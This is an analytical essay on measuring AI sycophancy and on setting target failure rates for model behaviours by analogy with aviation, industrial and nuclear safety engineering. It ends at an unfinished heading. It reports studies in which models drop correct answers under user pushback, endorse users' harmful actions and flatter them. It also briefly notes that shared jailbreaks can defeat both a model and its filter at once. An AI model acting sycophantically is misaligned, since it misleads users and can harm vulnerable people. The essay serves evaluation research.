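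Testers could also raise or lower a model's score considerably by including more or fewer hard cases. A user's stated opinion moved models about 40 points more on stories where their own answers were already split than on stories where they always gave the same verdict. Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most split, against 25.5 points overall. But the user's opinion still moved it by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21.

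The arithmetic questions have correct answers, so we can tell whether a model that changed its answer moved toward the correct one or away from it. When a user stated the opposite view, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 points. Under several kinds of pushback it began to write out its calculations, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new work. A raw flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet 4.6, which was mostly correcting itself, from Haiku 4.5, which was mostly capitulating.

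Nine of the 11 models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, and the results may differ for models that reason before answering. Each replay also contained only one line of pushback, whereas a real user may argue for much longer.

### Where experts disagree

The failure discussed so far is a changed answer, but people also use "sycophancy" for flattery, excessive sympathy and keeping quiet about a problem. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviors by what the model goes along with and how openly. The table shows how many of the papers covered each behavior, and some papers covered several.

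| The model goes along with | Openly | Subtly |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone could check | Drops a correct answer for the user's wrong one (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion or value | Adopts the user's stance (30) | Leaves out evidence or alternatives that count against it (16) |
| The user's view of their own ability or character | Gives unearned praise (12) | Lowers its standards or defers to the user (1) |
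| The user's feelings | Endorses a reaction whether or not it is warranted (11) | Avoids feedback that might be uncomfortable (5) |

Most of the research is about checkable claims, which are the easiest to score. But we can't infer much about whether a model flatters people from how well it resists false claims. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic covered by ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate people who ask for personal advice.

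They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less on what counts as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that experts gave identical ratings.

The average rating across all 106 experts was very reliable (0.96), so as a group they ranked the behaviors clearly. But hiring 106 experts to grade every transcript is impractical. A standard formula for averaging ratings implies that it would take about 18 experts to reach a reliability of 0.8, and that two would reach only 0.31. Graders who read real transcripts might agree more or less than experts who rated short descriptions. Still, asking two people to "mark the sycophantic answers" is unlikely to produce a dependable count.

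The experts rated changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback as the most sycophantic behavior. When a model went along with claims and opinions in general, they rated open and subtle forms almost the same (averages of 1.13 and 1.20). When the behavior was directed at the user as a person, open forms averaged 1.15, with unwarranted praise at 1.74, but subtle forms such as a deferential tone averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral. Experts therefore disagree about whether a model that leaves out a criticism to spare someone's feelings has failed or is just being polite.

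Ye and colleagues note that a California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy as behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A grader would find this definition hard to apply because the transcript doesn't show what the user went on to decide.

Deciding what counts as a failure is still a problem when a model is the judge. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote responses with five levels of validation and had both people and models rate them. The models ranked the levels in the same order as people but used the rating scale differently. Applying a cutoff chosen from human ratings to a model's ratings could therefore produce quite a different failure rate.

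### Validating what a person did

People often ask models about things they have done or plan to do, such as whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding. No reference book contains the answer, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used human judgments as the standard.

They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, which are now fairly old. They measured how often a model explicitly affirmed the user's action, as a share of the responses that explicitly affirmed or did not affirm it. Responses that took neither side dropped out. The models faced three collections of prompts:

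- **Advice questions.** There were 3,027 open-ended questions about personal and social matters. Human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time.
- **Reddit disputes.** These were 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had decided that they were.
- **Harmful actions.** These were 6,560 statements in which someone describes doing something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

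On the advice questions, the models' endorsement rate was on average 48% higher than the human rate. The models endorsed the action about 87% of the time if that means percentage points, or about 58% if it means a relative increase. The paper's wording allows either reading, but its chart shows differences from the human baseline, which suggests percentage points. The same ambiguity affects the headline claim that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

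On the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is 0%, but only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model that answered at random would score about 50%. To separate flattery from poor judgment, testers would also need disputes where the community sided with the poster, or the same disputes told by the other person. A model telling each person that they were right and the other was wrong would be much stronger evidence of sycophancy.

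The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, but that rate includes only responses that took an explicit position, about 1,430 for a typical model. If each model responded to all 6,560 statements, explicit endorsements made up roughly 10% of its responses. That rate is much lower, but still bad when the actions include things like forgery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how this affects people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other over eight rounds of conversation.

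People who got the endorsing replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change either result.

This is good evidence that validation can do harm even when nobody can prove the validation false. It is weaker evidence about how much harm, because the comparison model disapproved, and disapproval may have caused some of the gap by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments that include a neutral model, which presents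 several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of the studies also include a model that challenges the user. These designs make it easier to tell the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

The participants also preferred the endorsing model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% better, said they were more likely to come back to it, and often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". This makes it hard to find sycophancy by asking users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of how researchers measure the behavior, criticizes the measures it examined because none captures how people perceive sycophancy. Human perceptions are worth collecting, but probably from people other than the one being flattered.

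### Whether a human baseline is fair

Unlike paired prompts, a human baseline can reveal when a model tells everyone that they did the right thing, because detecting this requires an outside standard. People who ask for advice also usually want a perspective other than their own, so it seems reasonable to compare the model's answer with what other people would tell them.

It is hard to decide which people a model should be compared with. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the human replies came from professional columnists and top-voted answers on Reddit. These advisers are unusual because they don't know the person asking or have to see them again, and their readers may reward bluntness. Close friends might well endorse the person's behavior more than 39% of the time. The replies also reflect largely American norms. The Reddit results held up when Cheng and colleagues checked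 them against judgments from paid online workers, but those workers were strangers too.

A human average isn't a target either. If people endorse 39% of actions and a model endorses 45%, the model may be too generous or the people may be too harsh. The preprint states that its goal was not to define ideal behavior for a model. The human average is more useful for comparing models with each other and for noticing a gap so large that no reasonable choice of advisers would close it.

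An assessor would do better to count individual failures only in cases where independent people overwhelmingly agree. If 95 out of 100 people think someone behaved badly and the model tells that person they did nothing wrong, the model's defenders should have to explain why. If people split 60 to 40, neither answer should count as a failure.

### When the user has a point

A model's answer should sometimes depend on what the user believes, because users often know things that the model doesn't, especially about their own lives. A target shift of zero would require the model to ignore that knowledge, which would make it much less useful.

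Suppose a model is 60% confident in A and 40% confident in B. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says the answer is B. By Bayes' rule, the model should now give B a probability of (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%, and change its answer to B. If the user's guesses were no better than chance, the model should stay at 40%.

Ye and colleagues describe a definition of sycophancy by Atwell and others that builds on this idea. It counts only the shift beyond what a perfectly rational reasoner would make with the same evidence. In the example, a model that moved to 95% would have 22 points of excess shift. The definition is appealing in principle but hard to apply, since testers rarely know how reliable a user is.

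Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show the problem with measuring only agreement with the user. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. The model had initially got half of the questions wrong, and the suggestions for those were correct, so accepting them meant correcting a mistake.

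| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic in the column for users, but the column for trustworthy sources suggests that much of the difference is a general reluctance to change its answer. Some of that reluctance may be justified, because half of the suggestions were wrong and a model with good reason to be confident should be harder to persuade. But a model that mostly ignores a textbook when the model has made a mistake has a fault other than sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also instructed models not to be sycophantic, which made them less likely to follow either the user or the trustworthy source.

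One proposal is that testers should judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. This seems right, because a model that drops a well-supported answer when the user sounds annoyed has failed even if the user happens to be correct, while a model that follows a credible but mistaken source has behaved reasonably.

It is difficult to classify cases in which a model gives up a correct answer because of a bad argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after each had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. No user in those prompts claimed to believe the argument or wanted a particular answer, so sycophancy is an odd name for the behavior, and gullibility may be a better one. When a user does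 make such an argument, though, graders need a rule for whether it was good enough to justify the change.

That rule doesn't need to include the model's motive, which a transcript doesn't reveal. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases.

### A criterion for two graders

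Two people are more likely to agree if they answer narrower questions than "is this sycophantic?" An assessor could write each test scenario in two versions with the same facts, one neutral and one in which the user makes clear which verdict they want, and run each version 20 times in fresh conversations. A scenario would count as a failure if it met all of these conditions:

1. In more than half of the neutral runs, the model gives a verdict other than the one the user wants.
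2. In more than half of the runs with the user's preference, it gives the verdict the user wants.
3. The user offers no fact, source or argument that would lead a competent person with no stake in the matter to change the verdict.

In the short story example, the model would fail if it recommended sending the story in six of the 20 neutral runs but in 15 of the 20 runs with the hopeful writer. In a test of pushback, the neutral version would be the same conversation without the objection, as in Huang and Zhang's control.

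The graders should label the verdicts without knowing which version produced them. They should judge the third condition from the user's messages alone, before they learn whether the user was right. The assessor should check how often the graders agree on that condition, because it requires the most judgment.

Chance will still produce some failures. A model that is equally likely to recommend either option, and is unaffected by the user's preference, will meet the first two conditions about 17% of the time. The assessor can estimate the number of chance failures by running the neutral version a second time and scoring that batch as if it contained the user's preference, then subtract that number from the failure count. The assessor should also publish the average shift, because a model that goes from six recommendations in 20 to nine in 20 has moved by 15 percentage points without counting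 as a failure.

This criterion counts only changed verdicts, which the experts most clearly recognized as sycophantic. A model that flatters everyone equally will pass, so the assessor also needs to compare its verdicts with human judgments in clear cases. The criterion also misses a fawning tone or omitted criticism if the verdict stays the same, and it counts a wrong verdict on a poem the same as one on a medical symptom. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) first decides whether a response is sycophantic and then grades how severe its consequences are, and an assessor could do the same.

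A model that never changes its verdict would also get a perfect score. To catch that, the assessor needs scenarios in which the user gives good evidence for changing the verdict, and should report how often the model fails to change it, much as a test of refusals should also report over-refusal.

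## How safety-critical engineering sets failure rates

Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors also have to decide how rare a failure should be. They start from what the failure could do to people. A jammed rudder can kill everyone on board an aircraft, so they require it to be far rarer than a broken reading light.

### From severity to a number

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. Aircraft makers in the United States can follow these limits.

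| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

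The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators began for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

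The limit therefore applies to each way of losing the aircraft, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all at the limit, the same fleet would average about ten catastrophic accidents over that period.

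The FAA doesn't treat its probability figures as accident-rate goals, and a low calculated probability isn't enough for it to accept a design. It doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, almost regardless of how improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. If experience shows that a supposedly one-in-a-billion failure can happen, the calculation doesn't make the design acceptable.

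IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers a much wider range of equipment. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of allowable failure rates. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time it is needed. For one that works more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, reprints the limits in a customer guide.

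| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The hourly limits are much smaller numbers, but they apply to each of the nearly 10,000 hours in a year. A system that runs all year at one dangerous failure per 100 million hours has about a one in 11,000 chance of failing that year, which is close to the SIL 4 limit for a system that has to act once a year.

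Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* how engineers can use a risk assessment to work out which safety integrity level (SIL) they need. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously about once every ten years, and an explosion could kill a worker. If the company decides that it can tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years, the pressure relief system may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The arithmetic is easy, but engineering can't determine how many explosions are tolerable.

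The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also starts with harm to people and works toward limits on the reactor. Its 1986 policy statement sets goals for people who live near a reactor. For example, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to their overall risk of dying promptly in an accident. The better-known limit of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation is a subsidiary objective. According to an NRC (1997) staff paper, it wasn't in the policy statement, and an advisory committee proposed it in 1987. The committee later asked the commission to make it a fundamental goal, but the commission refused, according to an NRC meeting transcript from 2000.

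The policy statement also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff found this stricter than the health goals it was meant to support, and the agency later adopted a different measure. The core damage objective is less reassuring for a whole industry than for one plant, since 100 reactors that just met it would average one core damage accident per century.

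### Five nines of what?

Operators of phone networks and cloud services often promise "five nines", which usually means that the service is available 99.999% of the time, or down for about five minutes a year. Availability doesn't measure how often the service gives a correct answer. A chatbot could be online all year and still help write phishing emails for anyone who asked.

Littlewood and Strigini say that availability is a suitable measure for systems such as airline reservations, where the loss depends on how long the system is down. They are more cautious about using it for air traffic control, where a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones with the same total downtime, and some kinds of wrong output may be worse than either.

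Five nines would also be a terrible standard for catastrophic failures per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would have a catastrophic failure about every 11 days.

In a 2021 blog post, "Nines of safety", the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a way to make such comparisons easier. He defines the number of nines as −log₁₀ of the probability of failure, so 97% safety is about one and a half nines. Repeating a risk *N* times reduces the number of nines by about log₁₀ *N*, as long as the total risk stays small. Taking the risk ten times removes one nine, and taking it 1,000 times removes three.

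US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, which is roughly eight nines per mile. The same rate works out to four nines over 10,000 miles, about what many people drive in a year, and just over two nines over a lifetime of 600,000 miles.

### What the numbers take for granted

The aviation figures depend on engineers knowing how people will use the aircraft. The FAA averages each probability over a typical flight and assumes that crews follow approved procedures and mechanics do the required maintenance. Software reliability also depends on how people use the program. When Littlewood and Strigini were writing, nobody could test a program under one pattern of use and reliably predict how often it would fail under another.

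Engineers also assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. The FAA's guidance covers events outside the aircraft such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. This makes sense because birds don't study an aircraft to find its weakest part. A saboteur would, and could make a one-in-a-billion combination of faults happen on the next flight. (Security engineers often rate the effort an attack would take instead.)

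The third assumption is that backups fail independently. Engineers rely on this to build very reliable systems from much less reliable parts. If two pumps each fail independently on one flight in 10,000, both fail on only one flight in 100 million. But if a single fuel leak can stop both pumps, the second may add very little reliability. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes such as fires, leaks and maintenance mistakes, and it counts multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent.

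The assumption that failures are independent is harder to defend for software. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a second copy doesn't protect against them. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses whichever output most of them agree on. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example of three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of system failure could be as high as about one in 100 per hour.

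### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program analyzed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

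They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such inputs, based on the programs' individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If these two had failed independently, we would expect them to fail together less than once in the whole experiment. The Irvine program would have given no protection as a backup for the Virginia one.

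Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way, so students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

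Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and said the result might not extend to others. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

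The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with this. The lower cost removes an old objection to the method, but it doesn't make the versions independent. If one model writes all of them, I expect shared mistakes to be a bigger problem than they were when 27 students wrote the versions.

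### Why testing could not reach one in a billion

Without independence, engineers have to show that the finished software is reliable enough by running it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long that would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

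The requirement is so hard to test partly because a flight computer makes so many decisions. At ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 during the flight, so it must fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. By the same calculation, testing a system that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second.

Fixing bugs along the way doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, programmers had repeatedly tested and repaired a program, and Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to its falling failure rate. According to the curve, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

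Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken about 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones rarely appear. A repair can also introduce a new, possibly worse bug.

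Both pairs left open whether software could be this reliable. A program might well have no dangerous bugs left, but nobody could show that by testing it for any practical length of time. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise says that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft electronics.

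### What aviation does instead

Aviation regulators ask for evidence of how a manufacturer developed its software, not for the software's probability of failure. The FAA calls this approach development assurance. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that those requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be.

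For software, the details are in an industry standard called DO-178, which has five levels, from E for software with no effect on safety to A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. At level A, developers must trace the code back to written requirements. They must also show that their tests exercise each condition in the program's decisions, and that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

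This can catch many mistakes, but it depends on having the right requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down. The function relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave a false reading, the software did what its designers had specified.

There is also limited evidence that the process delivers the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that the industry demands an extremely low failure probability, admits that nobody can prove it, and then accepts weaker evidence. They consider good practice a reasonable way to build software, but found little hard evidence of how much it reduces failures. Users of IEC 61508 hadn't agreed on what reliability to infer from following the practices for a given SIL. The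 standard recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

Some engineers argue that regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can provide it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two certification methods still means judging which is more likely to prevent accidents, which is a question about probability. They seem right. An engineer who can't justify a failure rate can still say how confident they are in it, and a regulator needs to know if that confidence is low.

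### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a useful test of the 1993 argument because companies have put them on public roads in large numbers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public started using them.

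Companies deployed the cars anyway, and public use has supplied much of the missing mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads (95% confidence interval, 39% to 99%). Waymo ran the study itself, and it is difficult to make a fair comparison with human drivers on the same routes, but this is good evidence that the cars prevent serious injuries.

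The study is weaker evidence about deaths, because it covered only about a fifth of RAND's 275 million miles and a lower rate of injuries doesn't guarantee a lower rate of deaths. Assessors would also have to decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. A strict count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars would include that death.

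Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, has described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". He told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% would then be about as hard as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, so a system that performs impressively in a demonstration may have completed only the first of many equally hard steps.

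This is one engineer's impression rather than a measured law, but it is compatible with the diminishing returns described in the 1993 papers. In the repaired program that Butler and Finelli studied, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four on average, so every nine took between one and two fixes. But finding the bugs for each nine took about ten times as much testing as for the one before. A company with a rapidly growing fleet may hardly notice this because its customers do the extra driving, but those customers are also exposed to the rare failures.

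### What carries over to language models

Safety-critical engineering sets the allowed failure rate according to the harm a failure could cause, and this approach also works well for AI models. Helping someone make a weapon can do more harm than flattering someone about a poem, so its allowed rate should be lower.

Testing is also more practical for language models than it was for flight computers, because no one requires a chatbot to fail on only one input in 360 trillion, and testers can run many conversations at once. Angell and colleagues sampled about three million answers from each of their models. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a test of that size would produce about 30 failures on average.

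Recognizing failures is the harder problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about whether the tests identified failures correctly more important. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. Knight and Leveson could check every output against a trusted program, but no such program exists for honesty or sycophancy.

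Layered protection carries over to AI models only if someone checks how the layers fail together. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 100,000 gets through. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also produce an answer that gets past the filter. If the filter misses half of the model's harmful answers, one harmful request in 2,000 gets through, 50 times as many. An assessor can check for this by running the filter on the model's actual failures instead of multiplying the two rates.

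Engineers can also design a system to do something safe when its parts disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. A model can decline a request when it and its filter disagree, but this will also turn away some harmless requests. The safe option for sycophancy is less clear, since refusing to give an opinion on someone's short story is a poor solution.

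The assumption about ordinary use is much less reliable for language models. Airlines fly certified aircraft with trained crews under approved procedures, whereas anyone can type anything into a chatbot, and people keep finding new uses for chatbots. Some users also try to make the model fail, and an aviation-style failure rate is a very poor guide to how often they will succeed.

Aviation's alternative to testing is also hard to apply to language models. Developers of flight software can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. A language model's refusals come from training that adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which of them implement a particular rule. Developers can usefully document their training data and review their procedures, but this doesn't show that the finished model follows the rule.

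Littlewood and Strigini suggested that when nobody can demonstrate a software system's reliability in advance, regulators could set a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's early years, and present it openly as a political decision about how much risk the public should accept. For a language model, this would mean choosing a failure rate that testers can check and being candid about the harm it still allows.

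## Setting a target rate for a model behavior

An assessor can set a target failure rate by deciding how much harm is tolerable and working backward:

target failure rate = tolerable harmful events per year ÷ (relevant requests per year × chance that a failure leads to harm)

Suppose a model gets 10,000 serious requests a day, or 3.65 million a year, for help with weapons that could kill many people. Suppose also that each time the model helps, there is a 1% chance that its answer leads to an attempted attack that would not otherwise have happened. A model that always helped would cause about 36,500 attempts a year. If society will tolerate one attempt every ten years, or 0.1 a year, the failure rate can be at most 0.1 ÷ 36,500, or about 2.7 in a million. At that rate, the model would help about ten times a year.

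### How much the inputs matter

These inputs are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten moves the target by one nine.

| Inputs | Target failure rate |
|---|---|
| Original case | 2.7 in a million |
| 100,000 requests a day instead of 10,000 | 2.7 in 10 million |
| 10% of failures lead to an attempt instead of 1% | 2.7 in 10 million |
| One attempt tolerated in 100 years instead of ten | 2.7 in 10 million |
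| All three of these changes | 2.7 in a billion |
| All three inputs changed tenfold the other way | 2.7 in 1,000 |

Two careful people could use the same formula and get targets a million times apart. A developer can estimate the number of requests from its own logs, though it has to decide which ones are serious. The chance that a model's help leads to an attempt to cause harm is much harder to estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that there is little data from past incidents. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about who might want to build a weapon.

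Researchers have started to work on such estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and uses AI models' test scores to help estimate how AI changes each step. Researchers have used it to build nine cybersecurity risk models. The method is better than a single guess about the whole attack, but many of its inputs will still be expert opinion where there are few incidents to learn from.

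An assessor should publish the inputs along with the target, and give a range for any input that is very uncertain. If the chance that the model's help leads to an attempt could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the target ranges from 2.7 in 100,000 to 2.7 in 10 million. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm more serious or harder to reverse, which is a good reason to use the strict end of the range for weapons.

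The formula also treats failures as independent, so it can badly underestimate the danger if someone finds a jailbreak and shares it with thousands of people.

### Choosing how much harm to tolerate

Whether a tolerance of one attempt in ten years is strict depends on how much harm an attempt is likely to do. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people, the tolerance allows a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that deadly.

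Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in other fields have set widely different limits for accidents of that size. For transporting dangerous substances, British regulators treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, Swiss regulators treat one in a billion as unacceptable and one in 100 billion as acceptable. The tolerance in the example is at the British limit for unacceptable risk. Meeting the British standard for acceptable risk would require a failure rate of 2.7 in 100 million, and meeting the Swiss one would require 2.7 in 10 trillion.

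These limits cover particular activities in particular places, so we can't simply apply them to a model that people use worldwide. Koessler and colleagues say regulators could instead base a tolerance on the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or on a direct comparison of costs and benefits. They think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, but they warn that doing one is extremely difficult.

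### The same calculation for sycophancy

Sycophantic failures are much more common than weapons failures. Most do little harm, but a model that agrees with someone in a crisis can do a great deal of harm. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a model about personal decisions, and 1% of these involve someone especially vulnerable, such as a person who wants to stop taking a medicine they need. Suppose also that if the model tells that person what they want to hear, there is a one in 10,000 chance that it leads to serious harm.

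There would be 3.65 million such conversations a year, so a model that was always sycophantic in them would seriously harm 365 people. If the company tolerates one case a year, the failure rate in these conversations can be at most one in 365, or about 0.27%. This limit is 1,000 times looser than the weapons target but far below the 9% that Anthropic measured across all guidance conversations. At 9%, the model would seriously harm about 33 people a year.

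For milder cases, it is better to start from one user's experience. If a person has 50 such conversations a year and should get no more than one sycophantic answer, the target is 2%.

A single target for sycophancy would hide how often a model is sycophantic with vulnerable people. Suppose one model is sycophantic in 2% of guidance conversations overall but in 20% of those with vulnerable people. It would meet a general target of 2% but seriously harm 73 people a year. Another model, sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in only 0.2% of those with vulnerable people, would miss the target but seriously harm fewer than one person a year.

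A model often can't detect which users are vulnerable. A person who asks whether to quit a medicine may not mention that they have a serious illness. If the model can't detect these conversations, it has to meet the stricter target in every conversation about personal decisions to ensure that it meets the target in these.

### What a stricter target costs

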